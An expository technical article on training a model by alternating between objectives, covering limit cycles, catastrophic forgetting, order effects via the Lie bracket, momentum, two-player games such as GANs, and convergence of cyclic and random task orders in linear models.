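# Training a model by alternating between objectives

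## What it means to alternate objectives, and why it might fail

A model can learn from two datasets by training on the first for a while, then on the second, then on the first again. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, trained the language model Llama-2-7B this way. They ran 500 training steps on examples of safe answers, then 500 on a task a customer might want (judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative), and then returned to the safe answers. They wanted the model to do the customer's task and still refuse harmful requests, even if the customer's data contained harmful examples. The schedule modestly lowered the rate of harmful answers.

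Developers also alternate between other pairs of objectives, such as imitating human examples and earning rewards, or fitting the data and keeping the model simple. In each case, the model might settle on parameters that work tolerably well for both objectives, swing back and forth between them for as long as training lasts, or learn one and make little progress on the other.

A neural network's behavior depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Training on an objective means adjusting the weights to push down a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some data. (Some objectives are rewards, which training pushes up. The sign changes and little else.) The usual method is gradient descent. A program computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

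w ← w − α∇f(w)

Here w stands for the weights, f for the loss and α for the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. In practice each step uses a small random batch of data, so the gradient is an estimate.

The formula contains only one loss, so during 500 steps on safe answers, the updates don't take the loss on film reviews into account, and it may rise or fall by accident. A run of steps on one objective is a phase, a change from one objective to the other is a switch, and two phases make a cycle, here of 1,000 steps. Huang and colleagues wanted to minimize the sum of the two losses. This sum, weighted if one objective matters more, is the joint objective, and its minimum is the joint optimum. No step in their schedule optimizes the joint objective directly.

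### Sequential, alternating and mixed training

Sequential training, which is common, gives each objective one phase and never returns to an earlier one. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites the open models Phi-3 and Llama 3 as examples. The developers of both models applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better.

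Mixed training uses data from all the objectives in every update. Alternating training falls between mixed and sequential training, and which one it resembles more depends on the length of its phases. Alternating every step or two is nearly the same as mixed training. If the phases are long enough for the model to finish learning each objective, every cycle repeats sequential training.

Mixing reduces the joint objective directly, but one reason to alternate instead is to save memory. To compute a gradient, software has to keep a computational graph, a record of the calculation that produced the loss. Fernando and colleagues argue that two different losses need two graphs, which take a lot of memory for a large model. The data formats also differ, since SFT needs one answer per prompt and DPO needs two.

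I would not lean too hard on memory as a general reason, and the measurements in *Lisa* show why.

Huang and colleagues had two datasets in the same format, prompts with answers, and mixing them took 48.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 50.9 for alternating. A developer can also compute two gradients one after the other and add them before updating the weights, which saves memory but makes each update slower.

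Developers often alternate between objectives because the data for them aren't all available in one place at the same time. In a fine-tuning service, the provider holds the safety data, and the customer uploads the rest after the provider has already trained the model once. Bertsekas (2015), in *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization*, gives the example of a network of sensors that each hold their own measurements. The sensors pass the current weights from one to the next, so none of them needs the whole objective. Companies can end up with a similar arrangement for organizational reasons, if one team handles safety data and another handles code, each with its own tools and deadlines.

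Alternating can also speed up training. Bertsekas notes that early in training, the gradient of one objective often points in roughly the right direction for all of them, so a step on that objective alone makes nearly as much progress as a step on the sum and takes less computation. The advantage fades near the solution, where the objectives' gradients start to point in different directions.

### The choices in a schedule

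Drift is how far the weights move during a phase from where they started, and it depends on both the phase's length and learning rate. A developer might use a small learning rate for safety data, to disturb the model less, and a larger one for a new task.

The share of steps each objective receives works like its weight in a joint objective, at least while the model drifts little in each phase. For example, 900 short steps on one loss and 100 on the other act roughly like training on both together with weights of nine to one. This stops holding when the model moves far in each phase, because more steps on an objective don't help once the model has reached that objective's optimum.

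The objectives can alternate in a fixed or random order. Fernando and colleagues propose tossing a weighted coin at every step to choose between DPO and SFT, so that the average step is a step on the joint objective. They also find that sequential training biases a model towards the objective it was trained on last. A long final phase in an alternating schedule can have the same effect.

### Compromise, limit cycle, dominance

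In a model with a single weight, objective A might have its lowest loss at 0 and objective B at 1. If the two losses are equally steep, the joint optimum is at 0.5. If each phase moves the weight 1% of the remaining distance to the current objective's optimum, the weight ends up oscillating between about 0.497 and 0.503, which for most purposes is convergence to a compromise.

If each phase now covers 75% of the distance, a phase on A takes the weight from 0.8 to 0.2, and a phase on B takes it back to 0.8. This is a limit cycle, a closed path that the weights repeat forever instead of settling. If phases on A cover only 10% of the distance while phases on B cover 95%, the weight stays between about 0.90 and 0.99. This is dominance, in which the model remains close to B's optimum throughout and the phases on A make little difference.

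Gürbüzbalaban, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2015), in *Convergence Rate of Incremental Gradient and Incremental Newton Methods*, credit Teuvo Kohonen with showing that gradient steps taken on quadratic losses in a fixed order, at a constant learning rate, may converge to a limit cycle. Bertsekas attributes this to an error in the gradient. The step on the first objective moves the weights, so the gradient of the second is computed at a slightly different point. The steps in a cycle therefore don't add up to a true gradient step on the joint objective. The error is proportional to the learning rate, and the size of the oscillation is roughly proportional to it too. Shrinking the learning rate over time can remove both, but it slows progress towards the end of training.

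Those results are for phases of one step each. At the same learning rate, five hundred steps can move the weights much further than one, so the swing can be much wider.

A limit cycle is easy to mistake for dominance. In the second example, a developer who tests the model only after phases on B would see 0.8 and might conclude that B dominates, but a test after a phase on A would give 0.2. The developer has to measure at both switches to tell the two outcomes apart.

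### Catastrophic interference

The worry that a network trained on tasks in turn will forget the earlier ones goes back to the late 1980s. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) credits McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) with bringing it to researchers' attention. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, and after it had learned them thoroughly, trained it on 17 sums involving two. Within one to five passes over the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network could not answer any of them. Ratcliff found similar losses in networks of several sizes and types.

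Both papers attributed forgetting, the loss of performance on one objective through later training on another, to shared weights. A network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, which is why it can generalize from one example to another, and also why learning something new can overwrite something old.

A network that seems to have completely forgotten a task may still retain some of what it learned. French describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently forgotten. Relearning was often very quick, though later studies found cases where the forgetting was more thorough. This matters for a schedule that keeps returning to old objectives, because a low score at a switch is a poor guide to how fast the model will recover in the next phase.

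In 1995 McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly argued for interleaving as the remedy. They took a network that knew a set of facts about plants and animals and taught it about penguins, which are birds but swim and cannot fly. When they trained it only on penguins, it learned fast but began to make mistakes about other birds. Mixing the penguin facts with the old ones made learning slower but did very little damage to what the network already knew. They suggested that the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus storing new experiences quickly and replaying them to the neocortex, which changes slowly. Their interleaving switched from one fact to the next, though, so it was closer to mixed training than to phases of 500 steps.

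Forgetting persisted as networks grew. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) observes that the field still has no agreed definition of forgetting. It also finds that forgetting occurs even when the task never changes, and that in a small classification experiment it rose sharply when the task switched. In language models, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) documents forgetting across the stages of training after pretraining. Merging the weights of two models, which others had recommended, did not help in that study. Better data may not be enough either. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that replacing legal training data with the same amount of general data did not consistently reduce forgetting.

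### Compatible and conflicting objectives

McCloskey and Cohen's sums did not contradict each other, since the correct answer to each sum is the same whatever else the network has to learn. Objectives are compatible if a single setting of the weights fully satisfies all of them, and otherwise they conflict.

If the objectives are compatible, each one's gradient is zero at the joint optimum, so a model that reaches it will stay there under any schedule. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues show that in this case the leading error term vanishes and convergence is faster. If the objectives conflict, their gradients at the joint optimum sum to zero but are not individually zero, so the first step of the next phase moves the weights away again.

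Safety and capability may look like natural opponents, but a model can answer different inputs differently. Refusing to explain how to steal a car need not interfere with fixing a bug. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, make this precise for mixed training in which the safety loss has weight λ. They bound the capability that the model gives up:

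capability gap ≤ λ × Σ D(x) × KL(safety answers to x, task answers to x)

The sum runs only over inputs x that appear in both datasets. D(x) is how often x appears in the safety data, and KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The proof compares the trained model with a hypothetical one that gives the task's answers on the task's inputs and the safety data's answers everywhere else. If the datasets share no inputs, this model satisfies both objectives, so the bound is zero.

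In the experiments, fine-tuning on code reduced capability the least. This fits the theory, because the dataset used in place of safety data consisted of general instructions, which overlap little with code. But that dataset was not a set of refusals, so this is more a test of overlap than of safety.

The proof also assumes that the model can learn the imaginary model's answers exactly, but real training is less exact. Objectives with different inputs are therefore plausibly compatible, but not guaranteed to be. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 harmful requests, each paired with a safe response, with between 4,000 and 20,000 general examples. Although harmful requests and general instructions are mostly easy to tell apart, using more general data still led to smaller gains in safety, and using less led to a bigger loss of general ability.

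Even when a shared solution exists, training in long phases can miss it. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, trained a small network to sort images of blobs by horizontal position in one task and vertical position in the other. An extra input told the network which task it was doing. When the tasks were shuffled together, it reached 100% on both. When it trained on one task after the other, it forgot the first and applied the second task's rule to everything, ignoring the extra input. That input never changes during a single-task phase, so using it doesn't lower the loss. People, by contrast, do better after practicing one rule at a time on a similar task, sorting pictures of trees by their leaves or their branches.

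## Two simple problems solved exactly

The example of a single weight with two optima has a complete solution, and its formulas give the outcome of any schedule. Let objective A have its optimum at w = 1 and objective B at w = −1:

f_A(w) = (a/2)(w − 1)²

f_B(w) = (b/2)(w + 1)²

The curvatures a and b set how steeply each loss rises away from its optimum. A cycle is K₁ steps on A followed by K₂ steps on B, all at the same learning rate η.

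### One weight, two optima

The gradient of f_A is a(w − 1), so a step on A multiplies the weight's distance from 1 by 1 − ηa. A whole phase on A multiplies it by p = (1 − ηa)^K₁, and a whole phase on B multiplies the distance from −1 by q = (1 − ηb)^K₂. If the learning rate is small enough, p and q both lie between 0 and 1. The two phases act on the weight as follows:

phase on A: w → 1 + p(w − 1)

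phase on B: w → −1 + q(w + 1)

full cycle: w → pq·w + q(1 − p) − (1 − q)

Two runs that start from different weights get closer by a factor of pq in every cycle. Since pq is less than 1, every run ends up in the same limit cycle, and the starting point stops mattering. To find the cycle, set the weight after a full cycle equal to the weight before it:

weight after A = (1 − 2p + pq)/(1 − pq)

weight after B = (−1 + 2q − pq)/(1 − pq)

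swing = 2(1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − pq)

With a = b = 1 and η = 0.1, the joint optimum is at 0, where the two losses add up to 1.

| Steps per phase | Weight after A | Weight after B | Swing | Sum of losses at a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0.97 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Each step removes 10% of the remaining difference between the weight and its limit cycle, so longer phases widen the cycle without slowing the approach to it. The natural unit for phase length is 1/(ηa), here ten steps, in which the weight covers about two thirds of the distance to the current optimum. Phases much shorter than this keep the weight near a compromise between the optima, while much longer ones make it swing widely between them.

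A real network has many directions in weight space, with very different curvatures, so the same schedule can make the weights swing back and forth in steep directions while they hardly move in flat ones. With the table's 50-step phases, the swing would be only 0.005 in a direction with a curvature of 0.001 instead of 1.

When phases are short, 1 − p is close to ηaK₁ and 1 − q to ηbK₂. Both switch points then approach

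(aK₁ − bK₂)/(aK₁ + bK₂)

which is the minimum of K₁f_A + K₂f_B, the joint objective weighted by steps. For example, three steps on A for each step on B, with equal curvatures, should bring the weight to 0.5. At η = 0.01 it stays between 0.492 and 0.508. If both phases are a hundred times longer, the ratio is still three to one, but the weight now swings between −0.29 and 0.94.

One objective dominates only when the two make unequal progress in their phases. Suppose a = 10, b = 1 and η = 0.05, with ten steps per phase. A phase on A removes 99.9% of the distance to A's optimum, while a phase on B removes only 40% of the distance to B's. The weight is at 1.00 after A and about 0.20 after B, so it is still on A's side of the midpoint when B's phase ends. The dominance is mild, since the weight moves 0.8 in each phase. With one-step phases the weight would stay between 0.81 and 0.90, but A's advantage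 there is mostly legitimate, because the joint optimum is at 0.82. Phases of 100 steps would end the dominance, because B's phase would then bring the weight to −0.99.

B's loss falls from 2.0 to 0.72 in every phase on B, which a developer could mistake for healthy learning. The next phase on A raises it back to 2.0.

### Shrinking the learning rate

For short phases the swing is roughly

2η · aK₁bK₂/(aK₁ + bK₂)

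With ten-step phases and curvatures of 1, lowering the learning rate η from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the swing from 0.97 to 0.10. *A globally convergent incremental Newton method* (2014) proves that lowering the learning rate has a similar effect on a method that also uses curvature.

If the learning rate is decayed to remove the swing, but so fast that its sum over all steps is finite, the weight can stop before it reaches the compromise. A rate proportional to 1/t, where t counts steps, avoids this because its sum grows without limit. Long phases also need a lower rate before the benefit appears. With 50-step phases, η = 0.01 still leaves a swing of 0.49.

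Learning-rate decay within a cycle also changes the compromise. An objective's weight is the sum of the learning rates in its phase, so an objective that always goes first, when the rate is slightly higher, has slightly more influence.

### Why order matters

The joint objective has no order, but a schedule does. A Taylor expansion shows how much the order matters for two small steps. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients at the starting weights, and H_A and H_B for the Hessians, the tables of second derivatives that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. A step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A, which changes B's gradient from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A. The two orders therefore end at

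A then B: w − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

B then A: w − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

with errors of order η³. Subtracting one from the other leaves

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Mathematicians call the expression in parentheses the Lie bracket of the two gradient fields. In the one-weight problem it equals −2ab everywhere. With a = b = 1 and η = 0.1, finishing on B leaves the weight 0.02 closer to B's optimum than finishing on A does.

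The same subtraction for whole phases gives a gap of 2(1 − p)(1 − q), the numerator of the swing formula. Each cycle adds a gap of this size and multiplies what remains of the earlier gaps by pq. The swing is the sum of all these contributions.

If A and B had the same optimum, the bracket would be zero with one weight. With more weights, it can be nonzero before training reaches the shared optimum, which is why order can affect even the projections between compatible tasks in linear models.

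A developer who tosses a coin to decide which objective goes first gets, on average,

w − η(g_A + g_B) + (η²/2)(H_B g_A + H_A g_B)

The last pair of terms is the gradient of g_A · g_B, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Compared with one mixed step on the sum, random order therefore adds a small push towards weights where the gradients agree. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) used this expansion to explain Reptile, the paper's method for finding starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. Reptile trains on one task for k steps, then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result. In Reptile the two losses come from different batches of the same task, so the push favours weights where a step on one batch also helps with the others. Relative to the ordinary gradient, the push grows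 in proportion to η and k − 1, but the expansion only holds while ηk is small, which may well exclude a phase of several hundred steps.

The push towards agreement depends on the baseline. *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis* (Dherin, 2023) uses the smooth path that infinitely small steps on the sum would follow. Compared with that path, a mixed step of ordinary size drifts towards regions where the gradients disagree. Two successive steps don't have this drift. They move towards flatter regions of each loss, and the bracket adds a term whose sign depends on their order. Random order cancels the bracket on average, so randomly ordered steps appear to push towards agreement only because the mixed step drifts towards disagreement.

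Agreement between the gradients isn't always useful either. In the one-weight problem, the gradients agree only outside the interval between the optima. At η = 0.1, a mixed step reduces the distance from the compromise to 80% of its starting value, while the average of the two orders reduces it only to 81%.

### How far the order formula reaches

For single small steps, measurements on neural networks match the formula closely. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) reports gaps of 99% to 100% of the predicted size in small image classifiers at learning rates up to 0.01. In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) trained small adapters on nine transformers and found a median ratio of 1.002 between measurement and prediction. They also estimated the learning rate at which the order gap reaches a tenth of the combined step. This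 rate varied by three orders of magnitude across models and pairs of tasks, so a rate low enough that order hardly matters for one pair may be far too high for another.

Predicting how the gap affects a model's performance is harder. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) used the bracket to choose which order of two datasets would give the lower loss on a third. The choice was right about 98% of the time after one step on each dataset and about 73% after twenty. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's prediction failed in a stricter test, in which they estimated the bracket on one sample, trained on a second and measured the effect on a third. Sweeney computed the bracket from training batches, which may explain part of the difference.

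Kwapong tested whether the bracket, recorded during the first 20 steps on a new task, could rank how much of the old task a network would forget over a full run of roughly 400 steps. For networks that had learned the old task well and were forgetting it slowly, the rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For a network that had only half learned the old task, it was −0.12. Such a network still has a large gradient on the old task, so most of the forgetting comes from moving directly up that gradient, which the bracket doesn't measure.

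Order can matter even when the gradients are nearly perpendicular, because the bracket also depends on curvature. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, observed consecutive reinforcement learning updates partly undoing each other in that situation. The order of training can also be detectable in the finished weights. *Commutator Memory* (2026) projected the difference between two trained language models onto the bracket and identified which model came from which order in 92% of cases, although the signal weakened with further training.

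### Momentum across a switch

Most training uses momentum, which combines each new gradient with a decaying sum of earlier ones:

v ← μv − η∇f(w)

w ← w + v

The velocity v still points towards A's optimum when training switches to B. With μ = 0.9, the inherited velocity alone would move the weights nine times the length of the last step on A, with about two thirds of that distance in the first ten steps. The effect is larger when the switch interrupts a phase that is still making progress, because v is close to zero after a long phase in which the weights have settled at A's optimum.

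Momentum also delays the effect of recent gradients. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculated that by the end of a window of K steps, the gradient from step r has had only a fraction 1 − β^(K−r+1) of its full effect, where β is the momentum coefficient. For β = 0.9, this is 10% for the last gradient and 65% for the one nine steps earlier. Because gradients from the first phase have had more time to act, the order gap grows in proportion to the learning rate η instead of η². Halving the learning rate would therefore halve this part of the gap, whereas it would quarter the gap without momentum.

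The memory an optimizer inherits from the previous task may not be the main problem, so clearing it at each switch may not be enough. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained three small language models on sentiment and then on news topics, and kept the state of Adam, an optimizer that uses momentum, across the switch. In one run, momentum inherited from the sentiment task added 0.017 to the part of the loss that came from no longer giving the old answers. Gradients from the news task that were at least five updates old added about 5.2. Clearing the momentum later, during the news phase, lowered the final loss on the old task in all six runs tested. For one model, though, most of this advantage disappeared when runs were compared at equal progress on the new task, so the reset may have helped largely by slowing the new learning. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation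 attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports a test that cleared the momentum at every task change. Training was still less stable than with the study's own method, which adjusts the size of updates during training.

Momentum can also make training diverge when the objectives don't conflict. *Resonance in Weight Space* (Banman, Peet-Pare et al., 2022) studied linear regression in which the inputs shift periodically but the correct weights stay the same, so the shift changes only the curvature of the loss. Without momentum, the one-weight problem with a shared optimum always converges at a small enough learning rate, because every step brings the weight closer to the optimum. With momentum, the weight behaves like a mass on a spring whose stiffness varies. If the spring is stiff while the weight moves towards the optimum and soft while it moves away, each swing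 goes further than the last. The paper derived the frequencies at which this resonance occurs, and experiments on regression with two weights matched the predictions. Resonance also appeared in neural networks, with Adam, and with shifts that weren't strictly periodic. When training uses momentum, a phase length can therefore be harmful because it causes resonance, as well as because it is too long.

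### Two players and one function

Some alternating schedules train two sets of weights against each other. The simplest example is the function

f(x, y) = xy

in which one player changes x to lower f and the other changes y to raise it. At x = y = 0 neither player can gain by moving alone. If both update at the same time, then

x → x − ηy

y → y + ηx

and x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η². The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by √(1 + η²) per step, at any learning rate. At η = 0.1 this is only 0.5%, but after a thousand steps the players are about 145 times further away than when they started.

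If they take turns, the second player responds to the updated x:

x → x − ηy

y → y + η(x − ηy) = ηx + (1 − η²)y

The matrix of this map has determinant 1 and trace 2 − η². For η below 2, its eigenvalues are a complex pair with absolute value 1, so the players rotate around the equilibrium with no lasting growth or decay in their distance from it. The quantity x² − ηxy + y² stays constant, which keeps them on an ellipse. At η = 0.1 the ellipse is almost a circle, and one lap takes about 63 rounds.

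Here alternation is better than simultaneous updates, though it still doesn't converge. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves the same contrast for players that each have many weights. According to *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), the running average of the alternating positions does converge, and its distance from the equilibrium shrinks like 1/t. Averaging also works in the one-weight problem if the curvatures are equal, because the average over a limit cycle is then exactly the joint optimum, however long the phases are. If the curvatures are unequal, the average can differ from the joint optimum, as in the earlier dominance example, where the average is 0.72 and the joint optimum is 0.82.

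Long phases are more dangerous with two players. While one player is fixed, the other has a constant gradient and no optimum to stop at, so n steps move it n times as far as one step. A phase of n steps at rate η is therefore equivalent to one step at rate nη, and the orbits stay bounded only while nη is below 2. At η = 0.1, the orbits stay bounded with phases of 19 steps, but with phases of 30 the distance from the equilibrium eventually grows almost sevenfold in every cycle.

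Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have this structure. One network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces each network to one number and shows that near equilibrium the game behaves like xy. While the generator's output is away from the real data, the discriminator's slope steepens and pushes the output back. The slope is steepest when the output reaches the data, so the output overshoots and the process repeats on the other side. A penalty on the discriminator's gradient stops this. In the xy game, adding (γ/2)y² to the second player's loss lowers the determinant from 1 to 1 − ηγ, and for a small enough learning rate the orbits spiral inwards. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that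 training with a newer GAN loss also circles forever without such a penalty and converges locally with one.

Alternating between two losses on the same weights differs from the xy game because training can descend the sum of the losses. With small enough steps, the combined updates follow gradient descent on that sum, whose Hessian H_A + H_B is symmetric and has only real eigenvalues, so the motion grows or decays without rotating. In the xy game, each player controls its own weights and the two losses sum to zero. The matrix governing the players' updates has purely imaginary eigenvalues, which produce rotation. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) traced convergence problems in GANs to eigenvalues with no real part or a large imaginary part. A smaller learning rate therefore narrows the limit cycle in the one-weight problem, but only slows the rotation in the xy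 game. Safety tuning interleaved with task tuning normally resembles the one-weight problem, but it becomes a two-player game if the developer also trains a multiplier that rises whenever the model breaks a safety limit.

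## Linear models that cycle through the same tasks

Training can settle on a solution that the objectives share if they are compatible, unlike those in the one-weight problem, and mathematicians have worked out how quickly this happens for linear models. A linear model outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x. If the model has more weights than a task has examples, many settings of the weights typically fit the task perfectly. For compatible tasks, these sets of solutions overlap, and a developer who trains on the tasks in turn hopes the weights end up in the overlap.

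### Why fitting a task is a projection

Write X for a table with one row of inputs per example, and y for the correct answers. The squared loss is ‖Xw − y‖², and its gradient is

2Xᵀ(Xw − y)

which is a weighted sum of the rows of X. Any direction that leaves all the task's outputs unchanged is perpendicular to every row, so gradient descent never moves the weights that way. If it runs until the loss is zero, it therefore stops at the solution closest to where the phase began.

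Mathematicians call a move to the closest point of a set a projection. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, used this to write a whole phase as a single step:

w_t − w* = P(w_{t−1} − w*)

Here w_t is the weights after phase t, and w* is a solution that all the tasks share. P depends on the current task and removes the part of the error w − w* that affects that task's outputs, leaving the rest unchanged.

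Cycling through the tasks is then the Kaczmarz method, which Stefan Kaczmarz proposed in 1937 for solving a system of linear equations. It satisfies one equation at a time, always with the smallest possible change. A task with one example corresponds to one equation, and a task with several corresponds to a block of equations. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) describes the method as the oldest published example of stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that now trains language models. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) reports that it also ran in the first medical scanner. In geometry, the same procedure is called alternating projections.

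### Two tasks at an angle

With two weights and one example per task, each task's set of solutions is a line, and the two lines cross at w*. Suppose they meet at an angle θ and the weights start on A's line. A phase on B projects the weights perpendicularly onto B's line, which multiplies their distance from w* by cos θ. The next phase on A does the same, so a full cycle multiplies the distance by cos²θ. This factor is 0.25 at 60° but 0.97 at 10°, where the distance takes 23 cycles to halve. Longer phases would not help, because every phase already reaches zero loss.

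The loss on A behaves differently. If A's input has length 1, the loss is the squared distance from A's line. Right after a phase on B, this equals sin²θ times the squared distance from the crossing. The table shows both quantities then.

| Angle | Distance from w*, 1 cycle | Loss on A, 1 cycle | Distance from w*, 10 cycles | Loss on A, 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.000 | 0.0003 | 0.997 | 0.0003 |
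| 10° | 0.985 | 0.029 | 0.748 | 0.017 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.250 | 0.001 | < 0.0001 |
| 60° | 0.500 | 0.188 | < 0.001 | < 0.0001 |
| 80° | 0.174 | 0.029 | < 0.001 | < 0.0001 |

After one cycle, forgetting is worst at 45° and equally mild at 10° and 80°. At 80° the weights have nearly reached the joint solution, while at 10° they have barely moved, but B's line is so close to A's that a solution to one task almost solves the other. After ten cycles the worst angle is about 13°. At 10°, a developer watching only the losses might think training was almost finished, although three quarters of the error in the weights remained. That error adds little to the loss on A or B, but it could matter for inputs unlike those in either task.

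Forgetting fades even when the angle is tiny, and Pythagoras' theorem explains why. Each phase moves the weights at right angles to the error that remains, so

‖w_t − w*‖² = ‖w_{t−1} − w*‖² − ‖w_t − w_{t−1}‖²

Each move reduces the squared distance to w*, which starts at 1, by the move's squared length, so the squared lengths of all the moves add up to at most 1. With two tasks, each move after the second phase is at most as long as the previous one, so the squared length of the move in phase k is at most 1/(k − 1). In this example, that squared length equals the loss that built up on the task since its last phase. Evron and colleagues tightened this argument and found that the average loss over two tasks is at most about 0.18/k for large k, whatever the angle. The distance to w* has no such guarantee and can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

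### Many tasks in a fixed cycle

With more tasks, a single pass in an unlucky order can be disastrous. Evron and colleagues constructed long sequences of compatible tasks after which the model has forgotten nearly everything. Repetition repairs this. For T tasks in a fixed cycle, with T at least 3, they bounded the worst average loss F after k phases:

T²/(24e·k) ≤ worst F ≤ min{T²/√k, T²(d − r)/(2k)}

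Here d is the number of weights, r is the largest number of independent examples that any task may have, and e is about 2.718. The number of phases is k, so the number of cycles is k/T, and the result requires more than T cycles. F is scaled so that it can't exceed 1. The paper's abstract shortens the upper bound to T² min{1/√k, d/k}.

With ten tasks, the first term drops below 1 and becomes informative only after 10,000 phases, or 1,000 cycles. The second term helps only if the model has few weights.

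One factor of T comes from the phases between two visits to the same task. The squared lengths of ten moves of length 0.1 add up to only 0.1, but if the moves all point the same way, they move the weights a full unit away from the first task's solutions. The other factor comes from the fact that k phases contain only k/T cycles.

Later work has narrowed the gap. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) credit Kong and colleagues with a bound of order T³/k, which doesn't depend on the number of weights. This bound is still a factor of T above the lower bound.

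Yu and Diakonikolas took the angles into account. For tasks with one example each, inputs of length 1 and a starting distance of 1, their result implies

average loss ≤ (r − 1) × C/k

where r is now the number of independent inputs across all the tasks. C adds up, over every pair of tasks, the squared cosine of the angle between their inputs. If ten independent inputs have pairwise cosines of 0.1, C is 0.45 and the bound is about 4/k. The 2022 bound would be 450/k even for a model with only ten weights. If all the inputs are perpendicular, C is zero and a single cycle solves everything.

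### Random order

A fixed cycle makes slow progress when each task closely resembles the next. For example, suppose 128 tasks have lines that all pass through w* at evenly spaced angles. Neighboring lines are only 1.4° apart, so each phase barely moves the weights. One cycle reduces the distance to w* by about 4%, and halving the squared distance takes roughly nine cycles, or 1,150 phases. If the developer instead picks each task at random, each phase halves the squared distance on average. Evron and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they simulated 128 two-dimensional tasks chosen to be slow under a fixed cycle.

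They also proved that random order removes the factor T², giving a bound of 9(d − r)/k, where r is the average number of independent examples per task. This bound still depended on the number of weights d, so it was useless for very large models. The 2025 paper by Evron and colleagues gave the first bound that doesn't depend on d, which is of order 1/k^(1/4). *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) improved this to 1/√k, and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) improved it to 1/k^(3/4).

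Dereziński and Dong then reached 1/k, the best possible rate, relying largely on AI models. Gemini Deep Think linked the problem to a branch of functional analysis, but its argument was incomplete, and ChatGPT Pro then found an elementary proof. Ignoring constants, the number of phases needed to guarantee a loss of 0.01 fell from 100 million to 10,000, then to about 460, and finally to 100. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) extended the 1/k rate to larger steps, which overshoot a task's solutions.

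A fixed cycle can be faster than random order. If ten tasks have perpendicular inputs, a fixed cycle finishes in ten phases, while random draws take 29 on average to visit every task at least once. Yu and Diakonikolas argue that a fixed cycle is often faster in imaging because the equations are weakly correlated.

Random order still helps somewhat when no task is repeated. Evron and colleagues (2025) prove that after one random pass through T compatible tasks, the expected loss is at most of order 1/T^(1/4), so it approaches zero as T grows. In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) instead chose each next task greedily, picking either the one whose solutions lay farthest from the current weights or the one with the highest loss. Both rules beat random order on synthetic data and on image classification with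 a linear layer. But the paper also constructs tasks for which a single greedy pass leaves a substantial loss, however many tasks there are. Allowing tasks to repeat removes this failure.

### Classification with a fixed number of steps

All these results assume that every phase runs until the loss is zero, but the logistic loss, the usual loss for classifiers, never reaches zero. For a yes-or-no task with labels +1 and −1, the logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the model's output times the correct label. The data are separable if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. On separable data, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger. The weights grow forever, but on a single task their direction converges to the max-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the decision boundary and the nearest examples.

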